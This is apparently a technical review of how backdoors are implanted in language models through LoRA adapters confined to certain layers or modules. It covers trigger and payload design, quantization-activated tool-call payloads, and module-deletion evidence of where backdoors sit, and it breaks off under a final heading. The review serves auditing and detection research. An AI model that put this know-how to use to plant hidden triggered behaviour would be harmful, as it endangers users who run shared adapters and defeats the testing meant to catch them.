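# Backdoors implanted through layer-restricted LoRA fine-tuning: where the trigger is carried and what it costs benign performance

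## Background: low-rank adapters, backdoors and how both are measured

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. One way to install a backdoor in a large language model with little compute is to train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's own weights. The adapter can cover the whole model, or only some of its layers or some of the weight matrices inside them. Experiments with these restricted adapters provide evidence about where in the network a backdoor sits and how much installing it there reduces the model's ordinary accuracy.

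Adapters matter for security because people share them freely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, treat adapter distribution as a separate route of attack, alongside poisoned training data, direct access to weights and commercial fine-tuning services. The attacker does not need to take part in the victim's training and can post an adapter for others to download. To measure the scale of this sharing, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, counted the adapters for four popular base models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on 8 May 2025.

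| Base model | LoRA adapters | Other adapters | All shared adapters | LoRA share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,836 | 73 | 1,909 | 96% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 896 | 40 | 936 | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 783 | 67 | 850 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 796 | 52 | 848 | 94% |

That makes 4,311 LoRA adapters for four models. A plain search of the site for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results, but this figure is looser because the search matches only the word. Liu and colleagues argue that people hesitate to run a stranger's complete model when reputable makers offer tested ones, but will readily try a stranger's adapter because it is a small download and may improve the one task they care about. They then mostly run it on their own machines, where no provider monitors the outputs. The counts do not include how many users check an adapter first, so the belief that few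 do rests on this description of habits. Liu and colleagues also hold that nobody can inspect LoRA weights directly for a backdoor. This is true of inspection by eye, but researchers have built statistical tests that use only the weights, as Khilar (2026) did in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

### Layers and modules

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer in a stack computes a correction from the vector and adds it back, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. In this report, a layer is one whole block of the stack, counted from the input. Some papers also call a single weight matrix a layer, which can mislead readers about which parts of the model were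 trained.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly a token draws on each earlier token, its value matrix determines what the token takes over, and its output matrix writes the result back into the vector. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the standard formula for Llama-style models:

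$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\,]$$

The gate and up matrices each expand the vector. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The symbol ⊙ means that the two expanded vectors are multiplied entry by entry, and the down matrix shrinks the product to the original width. These seven matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part, are called modules.

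A backdoor can use both parts. The gate lets an entry through for some inputs and holds it near zero for others, which suits a behaviour that depends on a condition. Attention can move the information that the trigger is present from the trigger's position to the position where the model is writing its answer. The architecture doesn't determine which of the two an adapter has to change, because the frozen model already does a lot of both.

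### The low-rank update

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each weight matrix W as it is and training two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which is far smaller than d or k. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. Hu and colleagues also multiply the update by a constant, α/r, which reduces the need to retune other settings when r changes. After training, the owner can keep A and B in a separate file or merge them into the model by adding the update to W. A merged model has the same shape and speed as the base model. An auditor who receives a merged model and knows its base model can subtract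 the base weights from the merged weights to recover the update, apart from rounding.

At rank r = 1, an update can only scale one fixed output vector. For an input x, the product Ax is a single number that measures how far x points in one direction, and B multiplies the output vector by that number. At rank 16, the update measures sixteen directions and mixes sixteen output vectors. The rank limits each matrix's update separately, however. An adapter on all seven modules of 32 layers consists of 224 such updates with the model's non-linear functions between them, so even a "rank 1" adapter can express a good deal.

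A low rank is enough for some tasks. Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and tested it on turning questions into database queries, using the WikiSQL dataset. Accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. When they adapted the query matrix alone, accuracy was 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.0% at rank 64, so the choice of matrices mattered more than the rank. They caution that a small rank will not work for every task, and give the example of a task in a different language from the pre-training text. A backdoor has to recognise one trigger and produce one behaviour, which looks like a narrow task by comparison, and there is no algebraic reason to expect a low rank to prevent it.

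Hu and colleagues left the feed-forward modules frozen throughout. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, later reported that LoRA works better when applied to all the weight matrices, especially the feed-forward ones, and that attention-only adapters do worse. These results from ordinary training give some reason to expect the same of backdoors, but a backdoor involves much less to learn than a reasoning dataset.

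The size of an adapter follows from the shapes. A matrix with d rows and k columns needs r × (d + k) adapter parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the 8B model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, 32 attention heads and 8 key/value heads. Each head is 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers wide, so the keys and values are 8 × 128 = 1,024 wide. For one layer, per unit of rank, that gives:

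| Module | Input width | Output width | Adapter parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| All seven | | | 81,920 |

The three feed-forward modules account for 55,296 of the 81,920 adapter parameters per layer for each unit of rank, or 67.5%. At rank 16 on all 32 layers, the adapter has 81,920 × 16 × 32 parameters, or about 41.9 million. That is roughly 0.5% of the 8.03 billion that *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists for the whole model. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up about 84 megabytes and the model about 16 gigabytes.

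### Confining an adapter by depth or by module

An experimenter can confine an adapter by depth, training it only in a layer band (a consecutive run of layers) and usually on the same modules in each layer. This tests how early or late in the computation a change can be made and still produce the backdoor. Confining the adapter by module, for example by training only the feed-forward matrices but in every layer, tests which kind of computation has to change. An experimenter can do both at once, but can infer little about one from a result for the other.

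Either kind of confinement also changes the size of the adapter. In Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on eight layers has a quarter of the parameters of a full adapter at the same rank. A feed-forward-only adapter has 55,296 parameters per layer for each unit of rank, compared with 26,624 for an attention-only one. If the feed-forward version carries a backdoor better at equal rank, some of its advantage may come from size. Hu and colleagues controlled for size in their own comparison by fixing a budget of about 18 million parameters, which allowed rank 8 on one type of attention matrix or rank 4 on two. Parameter counts are worth checking before concluding anything about modules.

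Confining the adapter to certain layers limits which weights change, but the effects still spread through every later layer, which processes the altered vector with its original weights.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

Khilar gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user includes a wrong guess. The experimenter alters a fraction of the training examples by putting a short phrase before the question and changing the target answer to match the user's guess. After training, the model still corrects wrong guesses unless the phrase is present, in which case it agrees with them. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the wrong guess is the payload.

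In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) sort triggers by whether they work through characters, words, whole sentences, syntax, meaning or style, and consider the last three stealthier. Li and colleagues add topics and cues in another language, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions instead of a string. The type of trigger matters for where the model carries it, because a rare word is recognisable from a single token, while a style or topic is spread over many.

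Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, in which fine-tuning changes a model's refusals or other safety behaviour generally, without a trigger. One adapter can do both, making a model worse at refusing harmful requests in general and worse still when a trigger is present. Measuring how much of the damage comes from the backdoor then requires testing the model with and without the trigger.

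### The three measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. Benign performance is accuracy on inputs without the trigger; papers also call it clean accuracy or utility. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. The counts below are invented. They are for a model like the one in the capital-city example and a comparison model trained the same way but without poisoned examples. Every test question contains a wrong guess.

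| Model | Test inputs | Number | Payload appears | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | With trigger | 200 | 188 | 9 |
| Backdoored | Without trigger | 500 | 10 | 440 |
| Comparison | With trigger | 200 | 6 | 176 |
| Comparison | Without trigger | 500 | 12 | 445 |

For the backdoored model, the ASR is 188 / 200 = 94%, benign performance is 440 / 500 = 88%, and the false trigger rate is 10 / 500 = 2%. In the comparison rows, the clean model also agrees with a wrong guess on 12 of 500 untriggered questions, so the backdoored model's 2% is not evidence that the backdoor activates without its trigger. The clean model's benign performance is 89%, one percentage point higher than the backdoored model's. With 500 questions, the sampling error on each accuracy is nearly three points either way (a 95% interval), so a one-point difference between two such accuracies could easily be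 chance. Many claims that a backdoor does not reduce benign performance rest on differences of about this size.

ASR can also be high when a backdoor has no effect. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of backdoor attacks, defines ASR on classification tasks as the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's target label. For BadNets, an early attack with a one-word trigger, it reports 51.5% on a sentiment task with two classes, 27.4% on a news task with four and 7.9% on a task with fourteen, all on Llama2-7B-Chat. These rates are close to one half, one quarter and one fourteenth, which is about what a model unaffected by the trigger would score if the test inputs were spread evenly over the classes and included ones that already belonged to the target class. Although 51.5% looks like partial success on its own, the model most likely barely learned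 the backdoor in these three runs.

Their false trigger rate, unlike the one above, measures how often the payload appears on inputs that contain an invalid trigger, which is a harder test than ordinary text. On a hate-speech task with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an attack whose trigger combines several words reached 93% clean accuracy and 100% ASR, but its false trigger rate was also 100%. Another attack on the same model and task also had 93% clean accuracy, with 99.5% ASR and a 4% false trigger rate. The two are nearly indistinguishable by ASR and clean accuracy, but the false trigger rate shows that the first responds to a much broader signal than its designer intended, which also makes it easier for a tester to find by accident.

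### Three kinds of evidence about location

Experimenters have three ways of finding out where a backdoor sits, and each answers a different question.

If an adapter confined to an early band of layers during training reaches a high ASR, changes in that band are enough to install the backdoor. This does not show that an unrestricted adapter would have used the same band, because the confined adapter could not change any other layers.

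Ablation means removing parts of the adapter after training to see which ones the backdoor depends on. The experimenter zeroes the adapter in some layers or modules, or restores the base model's weights there, and measures ASR again. If ASR collapses, this particular backdoor depended on the removed part. The experimenter also has to measure benign performance, because removing a part that the rest of the adapter relies on can break the model in general, and a broken model doesn't produce the payload either.

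Activation patching traces where the trigger's signal passes through the model. The experimenter runs the model once with the trigger and once without, copies the internal vectors at some layer from the triggered run into the other, and checks whether the payload appears. If it does, the copied vectors held enough of the signal to cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning may not have changed the weights at that layer, because a change that an early layer wrote into the vectors is still there many layers later.

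These measurements can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose an adapter has built two complete copies of a backdoor, one in the early layers and one in the late layers. Removing either copy alone does not change ASR, so the two ablations could wrongly suggest that neither band carries the backdoor. If instead the early layers recognise the trigger and the late layers produce the payload, removing either half destroys the backdoor. Yet an adapter confined to one band might still learn the backdoor from scratch by using what the frozen layers already do.

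Khilar found redundancy in a 32-layer model, where no window of four layers was necessary for the backdoor but the first eight layers together were. Khilar's detection method also reads a trace of the trigger from certain early weights, but restoring all of those weights to their base values left ASR at 0.97, so the backdoor did not depend on them. Khilar compares this with earlier work by Hase and colleagues on the gap between locating a behaviour in a model and editing it there. Khilar's models were small, the task was synthetic and the training was full fine-tuning, so the exact layers may not carry over to LoRA adapters on larger models. Redundancy could well be less common in a low-rank adapter, which has less room for spare copies, but that needs an experiment.

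Ablation is the evidence that matters for deleting a backdoor, and it has to cover groups of layers as well as single layers. Confinement results are more useful for deciding which parts of an unknown adapter to scan, because they show where an attacker could have put the backdoor, even if backdoors are usually elsewhere.

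## Confining the adapter by depth: an experiment on tool-calling models

Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, trained the same backdoor into four layer bands of one tool-calling model and compared attack success and ordinary accuracy. A tool-calling model receives a user's request and a list of tools, such as a calculator and a web search, and writes a structured call that other software executes. The payload is therefore an action, which in the task used for the comparison is a call to a logging tool that the user never asked for. Scoring needs no human judge, because it only requires checking whether the logging tool's name appears in the output.

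The experiment also involves quantization, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per weight (called full precision here), and people who run them on their own machines often cut this to 8 or 4. In Liu and Yan's models, the backdoor was dormant at full precision and became active after quantization. This extra condition, which an ordinary backdoor doesn't have to meet, accounts for most of the loss in benign performance.

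### Four layer bands in one model

The comparison used Hammer2.1-1.5B, a 28-layer model that its makers tuned for tool calling. Every adapter had the same rank and covered all seven modules in each layer of its band. Benign performance is the share of ordinary requests for which the model picks the right tool.

| Layers with an adapter | Share of depth | Benign tool selection, full precision | Benign tool selection, 4-bit | ASR, 4-bit |
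|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 100% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| First 9 | 32% | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| First 19 | 68% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Last 19 | 68% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The two 19-layer adapters make the fairest comparison, because they have the same number of parameters. Both include the ten middle layers and differ only in whether they add the first nine layers of the model or the last nine. Benign tool selection at full precision was 0.40 with the first nine and 0.30 with the last nine, while ASR was almost the same. The other rows change the adapter's size as well as its position. The 28-layer adapter has 47% more parameters than a 19-layer one, and the 9-layer adapter has less than half as many as a 19-layer one.

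In all four rows the model picks tools better after quantization than before, although quantization normally reduces accuracy slightly. The gain is largest for the first nine layers, where the score rises from 0.04 to 0.28. The full-precision scores also reflect a later training stage, whereas Liu and Yan report that training the adapter already determines how well the quantized model handles ordinary calls. The 4-bit column is therefore probably the better measure of how much the adapter itself reduces benign performance. In that column, three of the bands score between 0.28 and 0.33, while the first 19 layers score 0.43.

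Liu and Yan interpret the 4-bit column inconsistently. When they compare bands, they count a low benign score after quantization as a success for the attacker, and by that standard the band they went on to use is the worst of the four. Everywhere else they want the score to be high, which is reasonable because nobody would keep using a model that can't call tools.

They report one figure per band and no repeated training runs. Their smallest held-out set for this task has 300 requests. If the benign scores come from a set of that size, the ten-point difference between the two 19-layer bands has a margin of error of about eight points, before allowing for variation between training runs.

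### Agreement with the main results

Liu and Yan settled on adapting roughly the first two thirds of the layers and trained six models this way. The table gives each model's highest tool-selection attack success rate (ASR) across three quantized formats, and two measures of benign performance, each divided by the base model's score. An exact call has the right tool and arguments.

| Model | Layers with an adapter | ASR, best format | Right tool, relative to base | Exact call, relative to base |
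|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | First 16 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | First 22 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | First 22 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hammer2.1-1.5B | First 19 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| Hammer2.1-3B | First 24 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | First 19 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.21 |

The Hammer2.1-1.5B row describes the same model and band as the earlier comparison, but the numbers differ. The benign scores probably differ because the band comparison used raw accuracy. A score of 0.40 or 0.43 would then equal 0.97 of the base model's score if the unmodified model picks the right tool only 41% to 44% of the time. Liu and Yan don't report that base score, so readers can't check this. If this reading is right, the chosen band barely reduced the model's tool-selection accuracy, while the full-depth adapter cut it to about a third of the base level at full precision.

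The attack figures are harder to reconcile. In the main results, the highest ASR for Hammer2.1-1.5B is 0.82, at 8 bits, so the 4-bit value can't be higher. But at 4 bits, the band comparison gives 1.00, and a separate test of reworded triggers gives 0.90 for the unaltered trigger. With 300 triggered test inputs, the sampling margin around 0.82 is only about four percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B has a smaller mismatch of the same kind, with a highest ASR of 0.94 in the main results but 1.00 at 4 bits elsewhere.

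Separate training runs are the most likely cause. If so, ASR for the same model and layer band can vary by 18 points between runs. That is more than the 16-point gap between the adapters on the first nine and first 19 layers, so the 9-layer adapter's lower ASR may be noise.

Some of the ratios in the table exceed 1 because the training data also contained many clean examples of the kind of request in the test. Training on these examples can raise a model's score while the backdoor lowers it, and dividing by the base model's score mixes the two effects. Comparing with a model trained on the same data without the poisoned examples would separate them, but Liu and Yan compare only with the base model before fine-tuning. In their advertising task, where the payload is a recommendation for a particular travel company, Hammer2.1-3B has an even higher ratio of 2.08, measured on just 66 clean test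 examples.

### Full depth against two thirds on a second model

Liu and Yan also found an advantage for the confined adapter in a second model family. On Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, they compared an adapter on every layer with one on the first 22. After quantization, the full-depth version kept 0.69 of the base model's tool selection and the confined version kept about 0.93, both with an attack success rate of 1.00. They also tried two ways to protect tool calling at full depth. Adding a training objective gave 0.60 and adding more clean tool-calling examples gave 0.62, so neither improved on the original 0.69.

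Its cause is less clear. The confined adapter has 69% of the parameters of the full one, so it may do less damage simply because it is smaller. A full-depth adapter with about two thirds of the rank would have matched it in size and separated the effect of size from that of depth. Liu and Yan also didn't try the last 22 layers of this model, so the comparison supports using a smaller adapter but doesn't show that the upper layers are the ones to avoid.

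The confined model's score of 0.93 for picking the right tool also understates the harm to benign performance, because it doesn't count unnecessary calls. On requests that need exactly one call, the confined model averaged 1.8 calls and made too many 22% of the time. Its rate of exactly correct calls was 0.73 of the base model's. A version with neither a layer band nor a rank limit did far worse, averaging 4.9 calls and scoring 0.31 on the same measure.

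### An ordinary backdoor as a control

The paper's most informative comparison for ordinary backdoors is a brief control. Liu and Yan trained Qwen3.5-4B to produce the same tool-selection payload without restricting the layers or requiring the payload to be dormant at full precision. ASR was 1.00 both before and after quantization, and benign tool selection stayed at about 1.0 times the base model's level. They call this backdoor "always-on", meaning that it works at any precision, although it still needs its trigger.

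So the large losses at full depth are specific to the quantization setting. An attacker who wants an ordinary backdoor would gain little in tool selection by confining it on this model, because the unconfined version barely reduced benign performance. That also deprives defenders of a warning sign. The control covers one model and one task, and Liu and Yan describe it as standard supervised fine-tuning, so it may not have used LoRA. They also give no false trigger rate for it.

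### A payload that appeared without its trigger

Liu and Yan then ran one 9B model from identical weight files on two servers, one at full precision and one at 4 bits. Both servers offered the model three harmless tools and the logging tool. Given an ordinary question about the return on an investment, the full-precision model made the one correct call and stopped. The 4-bit model made the correct call and then called the logging tool nine times with invented identifiers. It called the logging tool in ten runs out of ten, whether or not the question contained a trigger.

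A second scenario gave the same result. The model had a slightly different set of tools and had to search the web for facts about Mars and summarise them. After a clean search result, the full-precision model wrote the summary, but the 4-bit model called the logging tool repeatedly until the run ended at the software's step limit.

In the server test, where the logging tool was available, the false trigger rate was 100%, and quantization alone was enough to activate this payload. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and Yan report a false trigger rate of 0.00 for the same payload in all six models and all three quantized formats. They attribute the difference to the test data. The ordinary test requests came with tool lists that left out the logging tool, so the models could not call it. Companies usually give a deployed agent the same full set of tools for every request.

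The server test is small. Liu and Yan ran it at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most likely next token, so ten runs of one prompt amount to little more than one observation. They also report an apparently opposite result for Qwen3.5-9B. The payload appeared in all 30 runs with the trigger in a tool's output and in none of the 30 runs with clean tool output. The difference might come from the tool lists or from the use of two separately trained models, but Liu and Yan don't resolve it.

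A high ASR in the band comparison could mean that the model recognises the trigger, or that it calls the logging tool whenever the tool is available. Without a false trigger rate for each band, measured with the logging tool available, the comparison shows where training can install the payload but not where the model detects the trigger. The argument-injection task, in which the model copies a marker from the prompt into an otherwise correct call, would be less prone to this problem because it doesn't need the logging tool. Its false trigger rate was at most 0.13, but Liu and Yan did not compare layer bands on it.

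Testers can avoid the same blind spot by running the model at the precision they will use in service, with every tool it will have there. Testing at full precision was still somewhat informative. When the prompt contained the trigger, the full-precision model never called the logging tool, but its output broke down after the correct call in all ten runs.

### Tool decisions and the middle layers

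Liu and Yan argue that the middle layers determine whether the model calls a tool, so an adapter must cover them to install the backdoor reliably. They also argue that changes near the output damage the strict format a tool call needs. This would explain why the first 19 layers were the best of the four bands, since they include the middle layers and exclude those near the output.

Studies of unmodified models support the claim about the middle layers well. Liu and Yan rely on *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simple classifier on a model's internal vectors to tell requests that need a tool from requests that don't. The classifier worked best at layer 23 of 32 in an 8B Llama model and at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the separation was nearly perfect. That only shows that the information is present at layer 18, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues also added a vector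 there pointing from "no tool" towards "tool". This raised the probability that the model would start a tool call, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a more exact test in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*. They built pairs of coding prompts that differ in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the model called a tool for one verb and answered in text for the other. They used activation patching on Qwen3-8B, copying the vector at the last position of the prompt from the "write" run into the "discuss" run. Patching at layer 24 of 36 produced a tool call on every held-out prompt. The effect was at the verb's position in earlier layers and moved to the end of the prompt in later ones. Layers 21 to 23 produced most of the signal against calling a tool, and later components turned the result into the first token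 of the output.

The effect also carried over to long conversations with many tools, though less completely. In these conversations, subtracting the average difference between the two kinds of prompt stopped 37% of the tool calls, and adding it turned 70% of the text replies into calls. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that such interventions first become effective 45% to 60% of the way through the layers in five models.

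Together these results place the decision roughly 45% to 72% of the way through the model. In Hammer2.1-1.5B, both 19-layer bands cover most of that range. The first nine layers cover none of it, yet the adapter on those layers reached an ASR of 0.84. An adapter can alter the decision through its effects on later layers, without changing the layers where the decision is made. Adapting the middle layers may help, but it wasn't necessary for a fairly strong backdoor in this model.

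The claim about formatting has much weaker support. Liu and Yan cite Wang and colleagues for the idea that a narrow band of layers handles the format of tool calls, but Wang and colleagues' intervention mainly changed whether the model entered tool mode. At the strongest setting on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of the model's tool calls that were warranted rose from 0.44 to 0.87, while the share with a valid format fell from 1.00 to 0.88. They intervened in one layer at a time and did not test whether the layers near the output handle formatting. Gong and colleagues found that later components turn the decision into the first output token, so changes near the output could interfere with calls, but this evidence is indirect and comes from models without backdoors.

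The 9-layer adapter had the worst benign score in the comparison, with the model picking the right tool only 4% of the time at full precision. Even at 4 bits it did no better than the full-depth version. Damage to the upper layers also can't explain this score, because the adapter left the last 19 layers untouched. Confining the backdoor to nine layers may force larger changes in each of them. Liu and Yan could have checked this by measuring how much each layer changed.

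Liu and Yan did not train an adapter on the ten middle layers alone, though doing so would have tested their account more directly. If the account is right, such an adapter should install the backdoor and do the least harm to benign performance. They say they kept the early layers because attention reads the trigger there, but none of their experiments tests that claim.

### Depth in ordinary fine-tuning

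Researchers have tried training only the middle layers when fine-tuning models for harmless purposes. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divided OLMo2 models into five equal segments and trained LoRA adapters in some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. On school mathematics problems, the 7B model scored 0.375 with an adapter on the second fifth of its layers and 0.28 with one on all layers. The 13B model scored 0.30 with the middle three fifths, 0.27 with all layers and 0.22 with the first fifth. Training only the last fifth of the 1B model also did worse than training all layers, scoring 0.135 against 0.19.

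*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for adapters that teach a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. The model had 48 layers, and each adapter covered 16 of them, at the same rank and on the same module. The middle band balanced safety and reasoning best, and an earlier and a later band both did noticeably worse. Because the adapters were the same size, this comparison makes Liu and Yan's preference for the middle layers more plausible. It also suggests that an adapter placed only in the early layers can do badly even with no backdoor to install.

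A study of forgetting suggests the opposite about the upper layers. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) wanted to teach a model new tasks without making it forget what it already knew. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the input, restores the original vector at one layer and measures how much of the correct answer returns. The restored vectors mattered most in the lower layers of Llama 2 7B, but in the higher layers of versions fine-tuned for mathematics or code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general knowledge is stored in the lower layers and that fine-tuning places task knowledge in the higher ones.

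Like any activation patching, tracing does not show which weights fine-tuning changed. Zhang and colleagues found that under ordinary LoRA, the size of the weight changes in each layer was only weakly related to the locations identified by tracing, and the lower layers changed substantially. Their training experiments are more relevant to confined adapters. They froze Llama 2 7B and then trained only a few layers, starting from either the bottom or the top. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam, and AddSub consists of simple arithmetic word problems.

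| Trainable layers | MMLU, from the bottom | AddSub, from the bottom | MMLU, from the top | AddSub, from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.95 | 3.29 | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 40.37 | 3.29 | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| 4 | 41.45 | 4.05 | 43.68 | 14.68 |
| 6 | 41.71 | 11.14 | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Training the bottom two layers lowered the general knowledge score by more than three points and did not improve arithmetic. Training the top two barely lowered general knowledge and raised the arithmetic score by ten points. This fits the poor result for the first nine layers of Hammer2.1-1.5B, but it conflicts with the idea that changes near the output do the most harm. If training the upper layers did as little harm in Liu and Yan's setting, training the last 19 layers should have given better results than training the first 19.

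Both results could hold if the kind of output matters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and AddSub asks for a number, while a tool call has to follow an exact structure throughout. Changes near the end of the model might break that structure but leave short answers intact. These studies didn't test this, and Zhang and colleagues trained at most six layers at either end in this experiment, so they also have no comparison with a middle band.

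The benign studies also disagree on mathematics. *DiaBlo* (2025), which tests a different way of training a small part of each weight matrix, compares four eight-layer blocks in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark that Zhao and colleagues used was 60.7% for the first block, 58.9% for the second, 40.5% for the third and 31.6% for the last. The earliest layers were the best here, but they were among the worst in OLMo2 and nearly useless in Llama 2. The models, training methods and tests all differ, so the best depth for harmless fine-tuning is a poor guide to where an unknown adapter might carry a backdoor. In Liu and Yan's comparison, ASR was at least 0.84 in every band, including one with no middle layers and one with no early layers.

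## Confining the backdoor to feed-forward or attention modules

Liu and Yan's adapters covered all seven modules in every layer of their band, so their comparison can't show whether the attention or feed-forward modules carry the backdoor. A group led from Rice University has tested this twice. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the modules of a backdoored adapter one at a time. *LoRATK* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a newer model and also measured how much a feed-forward-only backdoor harms an ordinary adapter when the two are combined. Both papers conclude that the backdoor sits mainly in the feed-forward modules, but the deletions support only the narrower claim that these particular backdoors needed those modules.

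### Deleting modules from a mathematics adapter

The 2024 adapter had a legitimate use, solving mathematics problems with Llama 2 7B. Liu and colleagues trained two backdoored versions of it, each triggered by a topic. In the content-injection version, questions about one company produce answers that name another, and the score is the share of answers that do so. In the sentiment-steering version, questions about a politician produce negative answers. GPT-3.5 rated how positive these answers were from 0 to 100, so a lower rating means a stronger backdoor.

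| Adapter | Content injection rate | Positivity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 76.21 |
| Backdoored, complete | 92.5% | 31.79 |
| Query deleted | 95% | 32.56 |
| Key deleted | 90% | 29.74 |
| Value deleted | 75% | 63.33 |
| Output deleted | 82.5% | 58.71 |
| Feed-forward deleted | 35% | 68.72 |

Deleting the feed-forward part cut content injection from 92.5% to 35%, far more than deleting any attention matrix did. The smaller differences in injection rate mean little. Every injection rate in the paper's tables is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests a test of 40 questions. If so, deleting either the query or the key matrix changed the number of answers containing the injected name by one, and deleting the output matrix changed it by four. Deleting the value matrix lowered it by seven, a borderline result, and deleting the feed-forward part lowered it by 23.

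Sentiment steering depended on more of the adapter than content injection did. The backdoor had lowered the positivity rating by 44 points. Deleting the feed-forward part recovered 83% of that drop, deleting the value matrix 71%, and deleting the output matrix 61%. Liu and colleagues describe the attention deletions as having a much smaller effect, which is true of content injection but not of steering. The three percentages add up to more than 200%, so the modules can't hold separate shares of the backdoor. They probably depend on one another, so that removing any of them disables most of the behaviour.

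The deletions also differ in size. In Llama 2 7B, the keys and values are as wide as the queries, and the feed-forward width is 11,008. An adapter with the same rank on all seven modules therefore has 58% of its parameters in the feed-forward matrices and about 10% in the value matrix. Even so, deleting the adapter's value matrix affected steering nearly as much as deleting its feed-forward matrices.

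Deleting the feed-forward part did not lower the adapter's score on MathQA, a multiple-choice test of mathematics problems. The clean adapter scored 0.302. After the deletion, the steering version scored 0.308 and the content-injection version 0.305, both slightly higher than before the deletion. But MathQA could show little harm, because the whole adapter added only two and a half points to the 0.277 that unmodified Llama 2 7B scores. Deleting part of it could hardly have lowered the score by more than that, unless the deletion broke the model and pushed its score towards the 0.20 expected from guessing among the five options. Thinking Machines found that ordinary LoRA training works better when it includes the feed-forward modules, so deleting them from an adapter that had taught its model more could well reduce performance substantially.

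### The same test on Llama-3.1-8B

The 2025 version gave a much cleaner result. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solely to implant a backdoor that produced hostile answers to inputs containing a fixed phrase. They again treated the three feed-forward matrices as one unit, counted the four attention matrices separately, and tried all 30 ways of deleting between one and four of these five units. ASR was 100% in the 15 cases that kept the feed-forward unit, even when it was the only one left, and 0% in the 15 that deleted it.

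All 30 results are for one adapter with one payload. Liu and colleagues also studied two other payloads, refusing ordinary requests and complying with harmful ones, but did not report module deletions for them. They also don't report ordinary accuracy for the models without the feed-forward part. The zeros are unlikely to come from a broken model, though, because deleting part of an adapter only restores the base model's weights there.

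In 2024, a third of the injected answers survived the feed-forward deletion, and the value and output matrices mattered for steering, whereas in 2025 no injected answers survived and no attention matrix mattered. The 2025 experiment used a different base model, payload and scoring method, and its trigger was a fixed phrase instead of a topic. Its adapter also had no mathematics skill alongside the backdoor. Any of these changes could explain the different results, so an auditor can't assume that the all-or-nothing pattern of 2025 holds for adapters with a real use, which are the ones people download.

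### Attention-only adapters learn the backdoor too

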